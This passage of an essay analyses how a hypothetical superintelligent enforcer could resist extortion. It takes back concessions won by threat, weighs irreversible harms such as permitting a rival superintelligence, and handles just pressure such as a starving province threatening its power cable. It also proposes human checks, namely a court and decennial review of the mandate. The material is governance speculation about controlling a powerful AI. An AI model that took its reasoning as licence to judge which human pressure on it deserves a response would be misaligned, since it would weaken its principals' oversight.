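Alternatively, an enforcer could resist most threats and take back any concessions once the danger has passed. Suppose an exemption is worth 5 a year to Russia and would last 20 years, so G is 100, and Russia would lose 50 if the threat failed. The threat is then unprofitable only if it succeeds less than a third of the time. If the enforcer usually finds the pathogen and revokes the exemption within two years, G falls to 10, and the threat is unprofitable as long as it succeeds less than 83% of the time. An enforcer that recovers quickly can therefore give in fairly often without being exploitable.

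The enforcer's mandate could state in advance that any exemption won by a threat is void as soon as the hostages are safe, much as courts refuse to uphold a contract that someone signed at gunpoint. It would also have to state that the published terms for disarming, such as safe exile, remain binding. Otherwise no ruler would trust the enforcer enough to surrender.

Extorters would respond by demanding better guarantees, as Escobar did. Someone with a pathogen would keep it hidden for as long as he wanted the exemption, which would prolong the danger of an accident. In that case, the enforcer might have been safer refusing at the start.

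Recovery also can't undo some harms. Mexico could arrest Ovidio Guzmán again, but an enforcer can't bring back Poles who died in a two-year occupation, and if it permits a rival superintelligence, it may not survive long enough to revoke the permission. The founders could reasonably rely on recovery for exemptions from inspections, trade restrictions and most limits on conventional weapons, but they shouldn't rely on it for exemptions that allow conquest or doomsday devices.

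### Pressure from people with just complaints

An enforcer that ignores all pressure might also ignore people it is treating unjustly. People without votes or money have often had no way to make the powerful listen except through hunger strikes or labor strikes. A hunger strike counts as extortion by the definition used here, and a strike by the workers who maintain the enforcer's power supply could too.

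Suppose a dictator is starving one of his provinces, and the ban on conquest keeps a neighbouring country from stepping in. The people of the province threaten to cut a cable that the enforcer depends on unless it allows a rescue. They may well be right that the rule needs an exception. Giving in would encourage others to make similar threats, but rejecting the request because it came with a threat would punish starving people for being desperate.

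The enforcer could answer every complaint as it would have if nobody had made a threat, so that a threat neither helps nor hurts the complainant. But this works only if the enforcer would have heard the complaint anyway. If it had ignored the province for years and held a hearing only after the threat to the cable, the threat would have helped, and other provinces would notice.

A mass protest, such as a strike by a million people, is also good evidence that something is wrong, and the enforcer would be foolish to ignore it. The enforcer can take account of this evidence without rewarding the harm the protest causes, but the distinction is hard to maintain when both come from the same protest. Surveys, secret ballots and uninvited inspections could provide much of the same information before anyone has to stop work.

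None of this helps if the enforcer has no authority to act on what it learns. In the night-watchman proposal, only a consensus of the major powers can change the rules. The people of a starving province would have no vote and no leverage, and the better the enforcer resisted threats, the harder it would be for them to change that. The founders could let an independent court suspend a rule where it is causing mass deaths. They could also require the principals to review the whole mandate every ten years, together with representatives of people who have no government to speak for them.
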